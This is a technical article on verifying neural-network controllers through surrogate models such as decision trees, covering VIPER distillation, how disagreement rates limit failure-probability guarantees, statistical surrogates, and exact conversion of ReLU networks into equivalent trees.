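# Verifying a surrogate in place of a neural controller: exact equivalence and approximation guarantees

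## Why a small model is verified in place of the network

A neural-network controller is a trained network that receives a machine's state at regular intervals (for a drone, its position, speed and tilt) and returns an action, such as a thrust or a braking force. Engineers use these controllers because reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and reward, has produced working ones for systems where classical control theory provides no solution. But nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in every situation, and a test run covers only one situation at a time. Formal verification is the attempt to find a mathematical proof that covers every state in a given region.

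Proving that a neural network is safe inside a feedback loop takes a lot of computation and often fails. Researchers therefore often train a much smaller model to imitate the network and prove the small model safe instead. Whether that proof also covers the network depends on how the two models are related, and close imitation alone is not enough.

### The loop, and what counts as safe

A controller, or policy, is a function that maps the observed state of a system to an action. The plant is the system under control, together with the rule that gives its next state. The controller and plant form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the controller takes the new state as its next input.

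A plant with a single number as its state is enough to show most of the difficulties. Let x be the position of a cart on a short track, measured from the middle, and let the action u simply shift the cart:

x' = x + u

Here x' is the next state. The track ends at −1 and 1, so the safety property, the condition that must hold at every step, is |x| ≤ 1. Suppose that a trained network controls the cart. A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the controller during verification, and for this cart it is the formula

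u = −0.5x

This action makes the next state x − 0.5x = 0.5x, so each step halves the distance to the middle. A cart that starts at 1 moves to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125. The cart is safe under the surrogate from every start in [−1, 1].

The general form of this argument uses an inductive invariant, which is a set of states that includes the starting states, excludes the unsafe ones, and that the system never leaves. For the surrogate, the interval [−1, 1] is such a set, because halving any number in it gives a number between −0.5 and 0.5. Checking a single step, for all states in the set at once, is enough to prove safety for all time, because every later step starts inside the set again. Control theorists often write the same idea as a barrier function. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a function B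 of the state such that a system starting where B is negative stays there. For a cart that starts strictly inside the track, B(x) = x² − 1 is such a function.

A loop can be unsafe even though every action looks sensible. For example, the controller u = −2.5x always pushes the cart towards the middle, but it pushes too hard. The next state is −1.5x, so a cart at 0.5 goes to −0.75 and then to 1.125, which is off the track. An open-loop query is a question about the controller's output on a region of inputs, without the plant. "Does the controller push left whenever x is positive?" is an open-loop query, and the answer for u = −2.5x is yes, even though the loop is unsafe. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) makes the same point that a learned policy that is robust at every time step may still violate safety once errors compound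 over a long run.

### What makes a network hard to check

Many of these networks consist of ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit splits the analysis into two cases. Once every unit's case is fixed, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyze, but n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases. Twenty units allow about a million combinations, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. Most combinations never occur on the region of interest, and good solvers discard them in bulk. Still, Marzari and colleagues class even the open-loop question as NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth on the hardest instances.

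Tools can avoid much of the splitting by computing bounds, meaning a set guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce on a region of inputs. This is faster, but the set is usually larger than the true set of outputs, and a closed loop feeds the excess into the next step.

Suppose a tool analyzing the cart starts from the interval [−1, 1] and uses only the fact that the controller's output then lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. It has to allow for x = 1 occurring together with u = 0.5, so its interval for the next state is [−1.5, 1.5]. Another step gives [−2.25, 2.25]. After five steps the computed interval extends to about 7.6 on either side of zero, while the true one extends to about 0.03. The controller is safe, but the analysis cannot show it because it ignores the fact that a large positive x always comes with a negative u.

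Early tools for neural controllers enclosed the network's outputs in a box and passed it to a separate analyser for the plant. Manganaris and colleagues report that the errors compounded rapidly, which they attribute to the wrapping effect, the overestimation that builds up when an analysis re-encloses a set in a simple shape at every step. Later tools keep the link between state and action by approximating the network with a polynomial in the state, with a bound on the error. The other standard remedy is to split the starting region into small pieces and analyse each separately. This becomes impractical with many state variables, since dividing the range of each of six variables into ten already requires a million runs.

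### Where direct verification stands

ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition among verification tools, is the best running record of their progress. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on twelve closed-loop problems. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and 9 outputs. The organisers kept the same problems as in 2025, and the list of verified, refuted and unsolved cases hardly changed. The improvement was mostly in speed, and mostly in one tool, JuliaReach, which cut the time for a proof about a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

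Some of the problems are now easy. All four tools prove in a few seconds or less that a cruise controller keeps its distance for five seconds behind a braking car. A quadrotor with twelve state variables and a network of three 64-neuron layers is another matter:

- The tool CORA needed 33 seconds.
- CROWN-Reach cut the starting region into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour.
- JuliaReach managed a proof only for a starting region a hundredth as wide in each direction.

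In one of the two hardest cases, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, which makes 500 passes through the loop. The only reported proof is from CORA, with the starting region shrunk to 40% of its width in every dimension. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high frequency of control steps causes the difficulty. In the other case, a spacecraft docks with another. Simulated flights look stable, but CORA's computed set of reachable states "explodes over time", and no tool has produced a proof for the full starting region. The organisers attribute this difficulty more to the nonlinear safety condition than to the network or the plant.

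Verification time depends on how a network was trained as well as on its size. The competition includes two controllers with the same architecture for the same navigation task, the first trained by ordinary reinforcement learning and the second on whole sets of states at a time. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second. If the network can be retrained, training it on sets is probably worth considering before using a surrogate.

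In a 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main bottleneck for closed-loop proofs and note that, with a typical method, the computed sets become looser as the time horizon grows. They also note that closed-loop verification lacks standard benchmarks. ARCH-COMP partly fills this gap, but with small controllers and plants whose equations are known. According to another 2026 survey, by Manganaris and colleagues, many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs, whereas the most capable robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models, which researchers have only begun to verify.

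### Decision trees: easier, but not easy

The most popular surrogate is a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests with an action at the end of each branch. Each test usually compares one state variable with a constant. In *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) verified this tree for a cart with a pole: if the pole's angle is at most −0.014, push left; otherwise, if its angular velocity is at most −0.201, push left; otherwise, push right. They used an algorithm called VIPER to obtain the tree by distillation, which means training a surrogate on the network's input-action pairs.

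A tree is convenient to verify because each leaf (the end of a branch) covers a box-shaped region of states, and the action is constant on that box. Nobody has to bound the controller's output. For the one-dimensional cart, consider the tree "if x ≤ 0, then u = 0.5; otherwise u = −0.5". The interval [−1, 1] straddles the test, so cut it at 0. The left half shifts right by 0.5 and the right half shifts left by 0.5, and both land within [−0.5, 0.5]. That is inside the starting interval, so the proof is complete, for all time. (The tree is safe without being good: a cart at 0.1 moves to −0.4, back to 0.1, and so on forever.)

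The method of Schilling and colleagues does the same for realistic plants, whose state changes continuously between one control action and the next. It repeats two operations:

1. Push the current set of states down the tree. If the whole set lies on one side of a test, it follows that branch. If it straddles the test, the algorithm cuts it in two and sends each part down its own branch. At the leaves, every part has a single action.
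2. Let the plant run for one control period from each part, under that part's action, and enclose all states it can pass through. The enclosure is a Taylor model: a polynomial plus an interval that absorbs the error.

The algorithm feeds the resulting sets back into the top of the tree. If, at the start of a control cycle, the new sets all lie inside sets already explored, the loop can produce nothing new and the result holds for unlimited time. This argument proves that the small tree balances the pole forever. Covering the time between control actions also matters, because a drone can leave its safety corridor and return before the next sampling instant, and an analysis of the sampling instants alone would miss it.

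Trees can also assign completely different actions to two nearly identical states, a drawback that networks mostly lack. When a set of states straddles one of the tree's tests, the test cuts it into pieces that can then move apart. The algorithm has to replace each cut piece with an enclosing box, which is its main source of error. With ℓ leaves and k control periods, there may be as many as ℓᵏ pieces at the end. On the same problems, a general-purpose tool for systems that mix discrete and continuous behaviour handled four control periods of the cart and pole in 22 seconds and stalled in the fifth, at the first cut.

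Schilling and colleagues study whether a tree-controlled system reaches a goal region while avoiding an unsafe one. Over unlimited time, this question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Over a bounded number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. The known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case.

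Both results hold even when the plant only adds the action to the state, as in x' = x + u, so the hardness comes from the tree. The undecidability proof starts with a program with two counters, a kind of program that can carry out any computation, and turns it into a loop whose three state variables are the two counters and the current line number. The tests at the top of the tree pick out the current line, and the leaf below carries out its instruction by adding to the variables. For example, a line that increments the first counter becomes a leaf with the action (1, 0, 1), which adds one to the first counter, leaves the second unchanged, and moves to the next line. The stop instruction sets the line number to 0. The loop therefore reaches a state with line number 0 exactly when the program halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs. The same construction shows that plain safety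 is undecidable if those states are treated as unsafe instead of as a goal. The bounded case uses a similar tree that simulates a Turing machine on a tape of fixed length.

I don't think this should worry someone with an actual tree very much if the tree is small. A tree distilled from a controller does not encode a computer program, and the one-dimensional cart has too few variables for the construction.

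In Schilling and colleagues' experience, the amount of computation depends mainly on how often a set of states lies on both sides of one of the tree's boundaries. A preliminary attempt on a harder version of the cart problem, in which the pole starts hanging down, failed.

The most direct comparison of verification times for a tree and the network it was distilled from concerns a quadrotor with six state variables. Schilling and colleagues collected 500 state-action pairs from the network and distilled them into a tree of depth 10. They report a verification time of 6.5 minutes in their text but 84 seconds in their table. Ivanov and co-workers, who verified the network itself in 2019, had to split the starting region into 16 parts, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes to verify. The gap is large, but it cannot all be attributed to the tree, because the two teams used different software four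 years apart.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, object to comparing the verification times of trees and networks, because the two need different solvers, whose run times are a poor measure of the models themselves. They therefore timed only small ReLU networks, in sizes from 2×2 to 16×16, all with the same solver. For each environment they generated 500 random open-loop queries of the form "is there a state in this box for which the policy's action falls in that box?", and kept the times for those where the answer was no. Verification time rose exponentially with the size of the policy. This supports shrinking a network before verifying it, but the experiment did not compare trees with networks or test either in a closed loop.

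### Which controller runs

One use of a verified surrogate is to deploy it in place of the network. The proof then applies directly to the deployed controller, so its validity doesn't depend on how closely the surrogate imitates the network. The quadrotor proof, for example, covers a drone controlled by the tree.

One can also keep the network in charge and use the surrogate only for the proof, usually because the network performs better. Kohler and colleagues distilled expert networks into some 40,000 small policies. These almost always matched the expert on simple control tasks but fell short on average on simulated robots and Atari games. None of them could solve the game Seaquest, which has 180 state variables. When the small model performs badly, people will want to run the network, and then the proof has to apply to the network too. In the cart example, the proof about u = −0.5x is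 correct whatever the network does, but if the network outputs 0.2 at x = 0.9, the cart still leaves the track.

A verification method is sound if every "safe" verdict it gives is true of the deployed controller. The same analysis of a tree can therefore be sound when the tree is deployed but unsound when the network is. A sound method may still fail to prove that a safe controller is safe. It may end without a verdict, or it may report a spurious counterexample, which is a violation found on the surrogate that the network never produces. These false alarms waste time but do not endanger anyone.

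The surrogate replaces only the controller. Engineers also build simplified models of plants, and of cameras and the image-processing networks behind them, but those raise separate questions about whether the model matches reality. For the cart, the rule x' = x + u is exact and the controller receives the true x. These assumptions are restrictive. Marzari and colleagues point out that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics, which are rarely available for a robot outside the laboratory.

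Under that restriction, saying that the surrogate represents the network can mean any of the following. The domain is the region of states the claim covers.

- Measured agreement: on a sample of states, surrogate and network choose the same action in some share of cases, called the fidelity.
- Exact equivalence: surrogate and network give the same action on every state in the domain, either because the conversion preserves the function or because an equivalence check has proved it.
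- A uniform error bound ε: there is a proof that the two outputs differ by at most ε on any state in the domain, so that the cart's network, for instance, always stays within ε of −0.5x.
- Containment: the surrogate is set-valued, which means that it returns a set of actions for each state instead of one, and the network's action always lies in that set.

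## What measured agreement proves and what it does not

Measured agreement is the easiest of these relations to obtain because it requires only recorded runs. But fidelity is an average over the states visited in those runs, whereas a safety proof covers every state in a region, so the system can still crash when fidelity is high. The possible crash rate at a given fidelity depends mainly on how long the system runs.

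Suppose the cart's network outputs −0.5x everywhere on the track except between 0.90 and 0.92, where it outputs +0.5. (A ReLU network cannot jump between values, but its output can change as steeply as one likes.) From 0.91 the cart moves to 1.41, which is off the track. Every start outside the spike is safe, because each step halves the cart's distance to the middle and the cart never gets back to 0.90. If starts are equally likely anywhere in [−1, 1], the spike sends the cart off the track from one start in 100.

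A comparison of the network with the surrogate u = −0.5x over 100 runs of 100 steps each covers 10,000 states. On average, one of them lies on the spike, so the fidelity is 99.99%. Lengthening the runs to 1,000 steps raises the fidelity to 99.999%, but the network still crashes from one start in 100.

### How VIPER trains a tree

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed VIPER to produce trees small enough to verify. Plain distillation from the network's own runs tends to go wrong in a feedback loop. The tree makes a small mistake, the mistake takes the system to a state that the network never visits, and the tree has no training example for that state. VIPER therefore lets the tree control the system during training and uses the network only to label the states. It repeats four steps:

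1. The current controller runs the plant for a few episodes (an episode is one run from start to finish). In the first round this is the network, and in every later round it is the newest tree.
2. For each visited state, the algorithm looks up the action the network would take and adds the pair to a growing dataset.
3. It draws a new training set from this dataset, favouring states in which a wrong action costs a lot.
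4. CART, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees, fits a tree to that training set.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best in validation.

The weights in step 3 come from the network's Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the network from then on. The weight of a state is

w(s) = Q(s, network's action) − min Q(s, a)

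where the minimum runs over all available actions. Give the cart one point for every step it stays on the track, and let its actions range from −0.5 to 0.5. At x = 0 no single action can push it off, so the weight is zero. At x = 0.95 a push to the right ends the run, so the weight is the value of all the steps lost.

Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which the policy with higher plain fidelity to the best policy earns far less reward. An agent walks along a corridor where a side exit near the left end gives a reward of T, the number of steps allowed, and the right end gives slightly less. The best policy walks left and takes the exit. A policy that always goes left agrees with it in every state but one but misses the exit and earns nothing, while a policy that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns within one point of the maximum. Weighting training states by how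 much reward a wrong action could lose also reduced the tree needed for a perfect score at the Atari game Pong from 7,967 nodes to 769.

### What the theory bounds

VIPER is a version, adapted to trees, of a more general algorithm for which Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee. After enough rounds, and with high probability, at least one of the policies produced along the way satisfies

J(copy) ≤ J(network) + T·L + Õ(1)

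Here J is the expected cost (the negative of the expected total reward), T is again the number of steps, and L is the training loss, roughly the weighted rate of disagreement. The last term does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors.

An expected cost is an average over runs, so a bound on it cannot exclude a single bad state. In the spike example, the network averages about 99 points out of 100, a score most people would accept. The theorem also requires a loss that is convex in the model's parameters, but the loss of a decision tree is not convex. The theorem therefore does not strictly cover trees, and VIPER substitutes a heuristic.

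The inequality limits how much worse the tree can be than the network. Someone who has proved the tree safe but wants to run the network needs a limit on how much worse the network can be than the tree, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

At the spike at x = 0.91, for example, the network's own action is as bad as any available, so the two terms in w(s) are equal and the weight is zero. With exact Q-values, VIPER would never draw this state for training, and a disagreement there would add nothing to the training loss. In practice the Q-values are often the network's own estimates, which are highest for the action it chooses. The weight is then positive, but only because the estimates and the network are both wrong at this state.

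### Errors that testing missed

Verifying the finished tree can still reveal a lot. Bastani and colleagues tried it on a toy version of Pong, in which a ball bounces around a box and a paddle at the bottom has to catch it. The state is five numbers, two each for the ball's position and velocity and one for the paddle's position. According to their slides, the network had 600 neurons. VIPER turned it into a tree with 31 nodes, and both the network and the tree played perfectly in testing.

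The proof uses the inductive invariant that a ball starting in the upper half of the box must be back there within 40 steps. The tree and the ball's motion are both piecewise linear, so the claim that some ball does not return can be written as a combination of linear inequalities. Z3, a solver for such formulas, searches for a solution, and if none exists, the tree never loses.

Z3 found a counterexample in under five seconds. When the ball starts near the right-hand edge, the paddle oscillates and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that region, and the other lengthens the paddle by one unit. With either repair alone, Z3 proved that the tree never loses.

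The network did not make this mistake, so the counterexample was spurious for the network. Bastani and colleagues add in a footnote that they have "no way of knowing if other counterexamples exist for that controller". The 31-node tree had a proof that covered unlimited time, and the network had a good test record, as before.

For the cart with a pole, the same authors proved a tree safe for ten steps, using a linear approximation of the physics. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extracted 21 trees with VIPER, with leaf limits ranging from 2 to 128, and tried to prove each one safe for 200 steps, but none passed. Their tool encloses the reachable states in boxes that are slightly too large, so an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm. They therefore also searched 100 million sampled starting states for real failures, and found them for 20 of the 21 trees.

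One of these trees, of depth 10, had a near-maximal average score and failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts. Only about one in 8,000 of the usual 1,000-episode evaluations would include such a start. A 99% chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 38 million episodes. The ten-step claim held for all three high-scoring VIPER trees that König and colleagues examined closely, and the failures occur after those ten steps.

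VESPA repairs trees by training them further, starting from the regions where the verifier could not rule out a failure. On the cart and pole, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7. On another standard task, in which a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a tree that provably reaches the goal from every start. The further training maximises reward without reference to any network, so a repaired tree may no longer match a network it once copied. The method therefore suits trees that will be deployed themselves.

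### From a disagreement rate to a failure rate

High fidelity does prove something about the network, and the amount follows from a short argument. Let H be the number of steps in a run. In this section ε stands for the disagreement rate, the average share of states on a controller's own runs in which network and surrogate choose different actions. (Elsewhere ε is a bound on the difference between two outputs.)

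Start two copies of the plant in the same state, and let the network control one and the surrogate the other. If the plant involves chance, give both copies the same random disturbances. As long as the controllers agree, the copies stay in identical states. If the network's copy fails and the surrogate's does not, the two must have disagreed at some step. Therefore

P(network fails) ≤ P(surrogate fails) + P(some disagreement within H steps)

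The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Summing the chance of a disagreement over the H steps gives H·ε, so

P(network fails) ≤ P(surrogate fails) + H·ε

The two runs are identical up to the first disagreement, so ε can be measured on runs of either controller, but not on some other collection of states. For example, a different faulty network for the cart might be wrong only between −0.001 and 0.001. It would agree with the surrogate on 99.9% of the track. But the surrogate brings the cart into that interval within ten steps and keeps it there, so the two would disagree on about 90% of the steps in a 100-step run. For the same reason, fidelity on a training set that VIPER has reweighted can't be used to calculate ε.

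For the network with the spike, the surrogate never fails, H is 100 and ε is 0.0001, so the bound is 0 + 100 × 0.0001 = 1%. The true failure probability is also 1%, so no tighter bound based only on these three numbers can hold in general. The bound is exact here because every disagreement causes a failure and no run contains more than one. If disagreements are mostly harmless, or cluster in a few runs, the bound overestimates the failure probability, but showing that requires more information about the disagreements.

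Because of the factor H, long runs require very close agreement. A controller that acts every 0.02 seconds takes 180,000 actions in an hour. To keep the added failure probability for that hour below 1%, the two controllers may disagree on at most one state in 18 million.

### A bound of 4.2

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) studies a team of drones, usually five, that exchange messages while they search for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. Farooq and Iqbal distilled each drone's network into a decision tree with about 1,800 tests. On 20,000 held-out examples, the trees chose the network's action 97.9% of the time. Trees given only the raw observations did so 78.2% of the time. Most of the improvement over that figure came from hand-designed features, such as distances to targets and neighbours.

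They then translated the trees into a probabilistic model and checked it with PRISM, a tool that computes the probability of an event in such a model. The computed probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the permitted 1%.

Farooq and Iqbal state the horizon bound as a proposition and apply it to their own numbers. With ε = 0.021 and H = 200, the added failure probability is at most 4.2. They call the bound vacuous, since no probability exceeds 1. Keeping the total failure probability under 1% would require ε below 0.0035%, or fidelity above 99.9965%. Even that requirement is too lenient, because they measure fidelity for one drone at a time, and a disagreement by any of the five is enough to make the two runs diverge.

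In place of the bound, they simulated the original networks for 10,000 episodes and compared the frequencies with the probabilities computed from the trees:

| Event | Trees, computed | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Minimum separation kept throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |
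| All targets captured | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The networks did slightly better than the trees on every measure. The safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, though the comparison leaves out two of the five safety properties, deadlock and loss of contact. Farooq and Iqbal attribute the small gap to where the disagreements occur. Only 7% occur when another drone is within two cells, while 68% occur in crowded regions where the messages are complicated. Their explanation is plausible, and the horizon bound does not account for where disagreements occur.

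The paper notes that PRISM checked a probabilistic abstraction, not the networks. Besides the 2% disagreement, the abstraction contains random noise at the leaves of the trees and a statistical model of the other drones, estimated from 1,000 simulated episodes. The paper does not claim that the abstraction's estimates err on the safe side. The results assume that the drones start at uniformly random positions, and clustered or adversarial starts could be less safe. The paper also recommends monitoring the system during operation.

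The abstract describes the simulations as confirming that verified safety properties transfer to the networks, which is too strong. The simulations measured the networks directly and would have given the same numbers without the trees. They do support a sound bound for a single network, since 20 collisions in 10,000 independent episodes put its collision probability below about 0.33% with 99% confidence.

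### What samples can certify

Suppose a surrogate is much closer to its network, and a test finds no disagreement in 100,000 independently drawn states. If the true disagreement rate were ε, the chance of finding none would be (1 − ε)^100,000, which falls to 1% when ε is 0.0046%. We can therefore be 99% confident that the rate is below 0.0046%. At that rate, the horizon bound for 200 steps puts the network's failure probability at most 0.92 percentage points above the surrogate's.

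This is a real guarantee about the network, but it has conditions:

- The states must be independent. Successive states of one run are not, so the test should take one randomly chosen step from each of 100,000 runs.
- The starts must follow the same distribution as in operation.
- The disagreements must be absent or very rare. At 97.9% fidelity, the same test would find about 2,100 of them.

The test would almost certainly catch the cart's spike, because about ten of the tested states should fall on it. It would miss a spike a hundred times narrower nine times in ten, and a network with that narrower spike would crash from one start in 10,000.

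The test already requires 100,000 runs. If the network controls the plant in those runs, one can watch for crashes directly. If there are none, the probability that a run fails is below 0.0046%, with the same confidence. This bound is 200 times tighter than the 0.92% obtained through the surrogate, and it needs no tree, distillation or proof. When a simulator is available, this seems to me a decisive objection to using sampled fidelity as a safety argument.

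This argument is weaker when nobody wants to let the network control the machine yet. Engineers could measure the disagreement rate on the surrogate's runs by operating a verified tree, logging the states it visits, and computing offline what the network would have done in each state. That gives a bound on the network's failure probability before its first flight. If they check every step of every logged run, the factor H also disappears from the bound. In that case, 100,000 whole runs without a disagreement put the added failure probability below 0.0046%.

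### Surrogates that predict whole runs

Another line of work samples whole runs and trains a surrogate to predict a safety margin for each run from a description of it, such as the starting position or the weather. The margin could be the smallest distance to an obstacle during the run, and it is positive if the run is safe. This surrogate replaces the controller and plant together.

Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, attach a guarantee to such predictions. Conformal inference turns a model's past errors into an interval for its next prediction:

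1. Simulate runs with randomly drawn parameters and compute the safety margin of each.
2. Fit the surrogate to half of them.
3. Compute the surrogate's errors on the other half and sort them by size. For a 95% guarantee, take the error d that lies about 95% of the way up the list.

For a new run from the same distribution, the true margin is within d of the prediction with at least 95% probability. If the lowest prediction in the parameter range is greater than d, a randomly drawn run is safe with at least 95% probability.

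The method assumes nothing about the network or the plant, and a poor surrogate only makes the interval wider. However, a 95% interval needs at least 19 runs in the second half, because with fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of errors on the list. Fan and colleagues' suggestion that these properties let the method work with any number of samples is therefore not quite right.

The 95% is an average over runs and does not hold for each starting state, as Fan and colleagues point out. For the cart, a surrogate could predict the margin exactly on 99 starts in 100. Its 95% interval would then almost always have zero width, and would be wrong at every start on the spike, even though the guarantee would still be correct.

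Li, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning*, use the largest error on a sample of K runs instead. They call it λ*. A theorem from scenario optimisation, which studies how far a solution that fits a random sample also fits unseen cases, says how large the sample must be:

error rate ≥ (2/K) · (ln(1/η) + 1)

Here 1 − η is the confidence. Guarantees stated with an error rate and a confidence are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Li and colleagues chose an error rate of 1% and η = 0.001, which requires 1,582 runs. A verifier then checks that the surrogate's prediction minus λ* stays above the required distance for all parameters. If it does, the driving system keeps that distance in at least 99% of runs, with 99.9% confidence.

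Here too, the network could be tested directly, since 688 runs with no violation support the same statement without a surrogate. Building a surrogate can still be worth the extra work because it can show which conditions are unsafe. Li and colleagues divide the parameter range into cells and compute how unsafe the surrogate is in each. Fan and colleagues similarly split the possible starting states of the car in the valley into 364 regions, and label about 89% of the area safe and 11% unsafe.

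Large prediction errors can also expose faults. In a scenario where another car runs a red light, Li and colleagues' surrogate predicted 26 of 3,000 simulated runs very badly. In these runs, the driving system had stopped in the middle of the road for no reason. When Li and colleagues discarded the runs and retrained the surrogate, λ* fell from 12.0 to 2.7. But the discarded runs made up 0.87% of the total, nearly the whole permitted error rate, and a guarantee computed without them covers only runs in which the glitch does not occur.

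### Using the tree to look for faults

A surrogate can also direct the search for failures. Random simulation is unlikely to hit 12 starts in 100 million, but a solver can search for a bad run directly. Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues tried this in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020) with a taxi that collects three passengers on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi's neural controller had two hidden layers, of 200 and 100 neurons. The surrogate they used for the search was a set of five decision trees of depth 10, which vote on each action.

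Their method is bounded model checking, which searches for a run of a fixed length with a given property. They write one formula with variables for the state and action at every step. Its constraints require that each state follows from the previous one, that each action is the one with the most votes, and that the run has the property. Every solution is a run of the taxi under the trees. They then compute the network's action in each state of that run. If the network's actions match those in the run, the network can produce the run too. Otherwise, they discard the run as spurious.

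In one experiment, Z3 searched for runs in which the taxi first collects a passenger who is not the closest. Using the surrogate, it took 0.25 to 0.49 seconds per run to find runs of six to nine steps, and 77% to 90% of them also held for the network. When the formula encoded the network itself, Z3 had not found even a two-step run after 20 minutes.

Bounded model checking also found real faults that had never appeared in numerous simulations. It produced examples of the taxi hitting a wall and examples of it driving in a loop without collecting anyone.

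Longer runs are less likely to survive rechecking. If disagreements were independent, an 85% survival rate over eight steps would mean about 98% agreement per step, which is close to the fidelity of the drone trees, and only about 2% of 200-step runs would survive. The method is therefore best suited to faults that develop within a few steps.

The recheck removes false alarms, but it cannot find faults that the search missed. When Z3 finds no bad run of a given length, the result holds only for the trees. For the cart, a search using −0.5x finds no violation at any length, so the recheck never tests the network at 0.91. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the procedure unsound and suggest a set-valued surrogate with containment as the remedy.

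## Converting a network into an exactly equivalent model

A model that computes exactly the same function as the cart's network must include the spike that the formula u = −0.5x lacks, so a verifier that covers the whole model will find the spike. Such a model always exists for a ReLU network, and an algorithm can build it from the weights without sampling any states. But the exact model can be far larger than the network.

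### From active units to branches

A hidden unit is active when its weighted sum is positive, and an activation pattern records which units are active for a given input. For all inputs with the same pattern, a ReLU network computes the same linear formula (linear here allows a constant term). When the input changes enough to switch a unit on or off, the network computes a different formula, so it is a piecewise linear function.

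Five hidden units are enough for the cart's network with the spike, if the sides of the spike are 0.001 wide. Their weighted sums are x + 2, x − 0.900, x − 0.901, x − 0.919 and x − 0.920. The first is positive everywhere on the track, and the other four turn positive one after another as x increases. Only five of the 32 conceivable patterns ever occur:

| Position x | Active units | Action |
|---|---|---|
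| up to 0.900 | first | −0.5x |
| 0.900 to 0.901 | first two | rises steeply from −0.45 to 0.5 |
| 0.901 to 0.919 | first three | 0.5 |
| 0.919 to 0.920 | first four | falls steeply from 0.5 to −0.46 |
| above 0.920 | all five | −0.5x |

Testing the units in order turns this table into a tree. If x − 0.900 is not positive, the action is −0.5x. Otherwise, the tree tests x − 0.901, and so on. Each pattern that occurs becomes a path ending in a leaf that holds the formula for that pattern. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) gives an algorithm that builds such a tree for any fully connected ReLU network with a single output.

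A verifier can now check each leaf. On the leaf for 0.901 < x ≤ 0.919, the controller adds 0.5, which moves the cart off the track, to between 1.401 and 1.419. The network takes the same action, so this counterexample applies to the network too.

### Building the tree for a network that picks an action

Many controllers choose from a short list of actions. The network scores each action, and the machine takes the one with the highest score. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert networks of this kind in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*.

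Their algorithm starts at the top of the tree and works downwards. At each node it keeps track of the states that can arrive there, which are the states that pass all the tests on the way. It then applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If some hidden unit is active for some of these states and inactive for others, split on that unit, taking the earliest layer first.
2. If no such unit remains, every score is a linear formula on this set of states. If two actions can each have the highest score somewhere in the set, split on the difference between their scores.
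3. Otherwise the same action wins throughout, and the node becomes a leaf with that action.

The algorithm works through the layers in order. When it reaches a unit in the second hidden layer, the tests higher in the tree have already determined whether each unit feeding into it is active, so its weighted sum is a linear function of the state. Every test in the tree is therefore a linear inequality. A side of a split contains states only if the inequalities that define it have a solution, which linear programming can check quickly. If a side is empty, the algorithm creates no branch for it, rather than building the full tree of 2ⁿ patterns and pruning it afterwards.

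(Chang and colleagues call the result a "soft" decision tree, because each node passes its linear formula through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function, and compares the result with 0.5. The sigmoid exceeds 0.5 exactly when the formula is positive, so the tree behaves like an ordinary one.)

The worked example has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and one hidden unit, which outputs z = max(x₁, 0). The scores of the three actions are 0.001, 0 and z.

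- At the top node x₁ can be positive or not, so the first rule splits there.
- If x₁ ≤ 0, then z = 0 and the scores are 0.001, 0 and 0. Action 1 wins, which gives a leaf.
- If x₁ > 0, the scores are 0.001, 0 and x₁. Action 1 wins up to x₁ = 0.001 and action 3 wins above that, so the second rule splits at 0.001 and both sides become leaves.

The tree has three leaves and none for action 2, which the network never selects. In the car-in-the-valley task, where x₁ would be the velocity and the actions are left, idle and right, this controller pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. Two of the leaves hold the same action, and the single test x₁ ≤ 0.001 would select the same actions as the whole tree. The conversion guarantees an equivalent tree but not the smallest one.

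Even in this example, the tree gives a solver a simpler formula than the network does. The tree's formula relates x₁ directly to the action, while the network's needs an extra variable z and constraints that force z to equal max(x₁, 0). In a larger network, every hidden unit adds such a variable, and bounded model checking repeats all of them at every time step.

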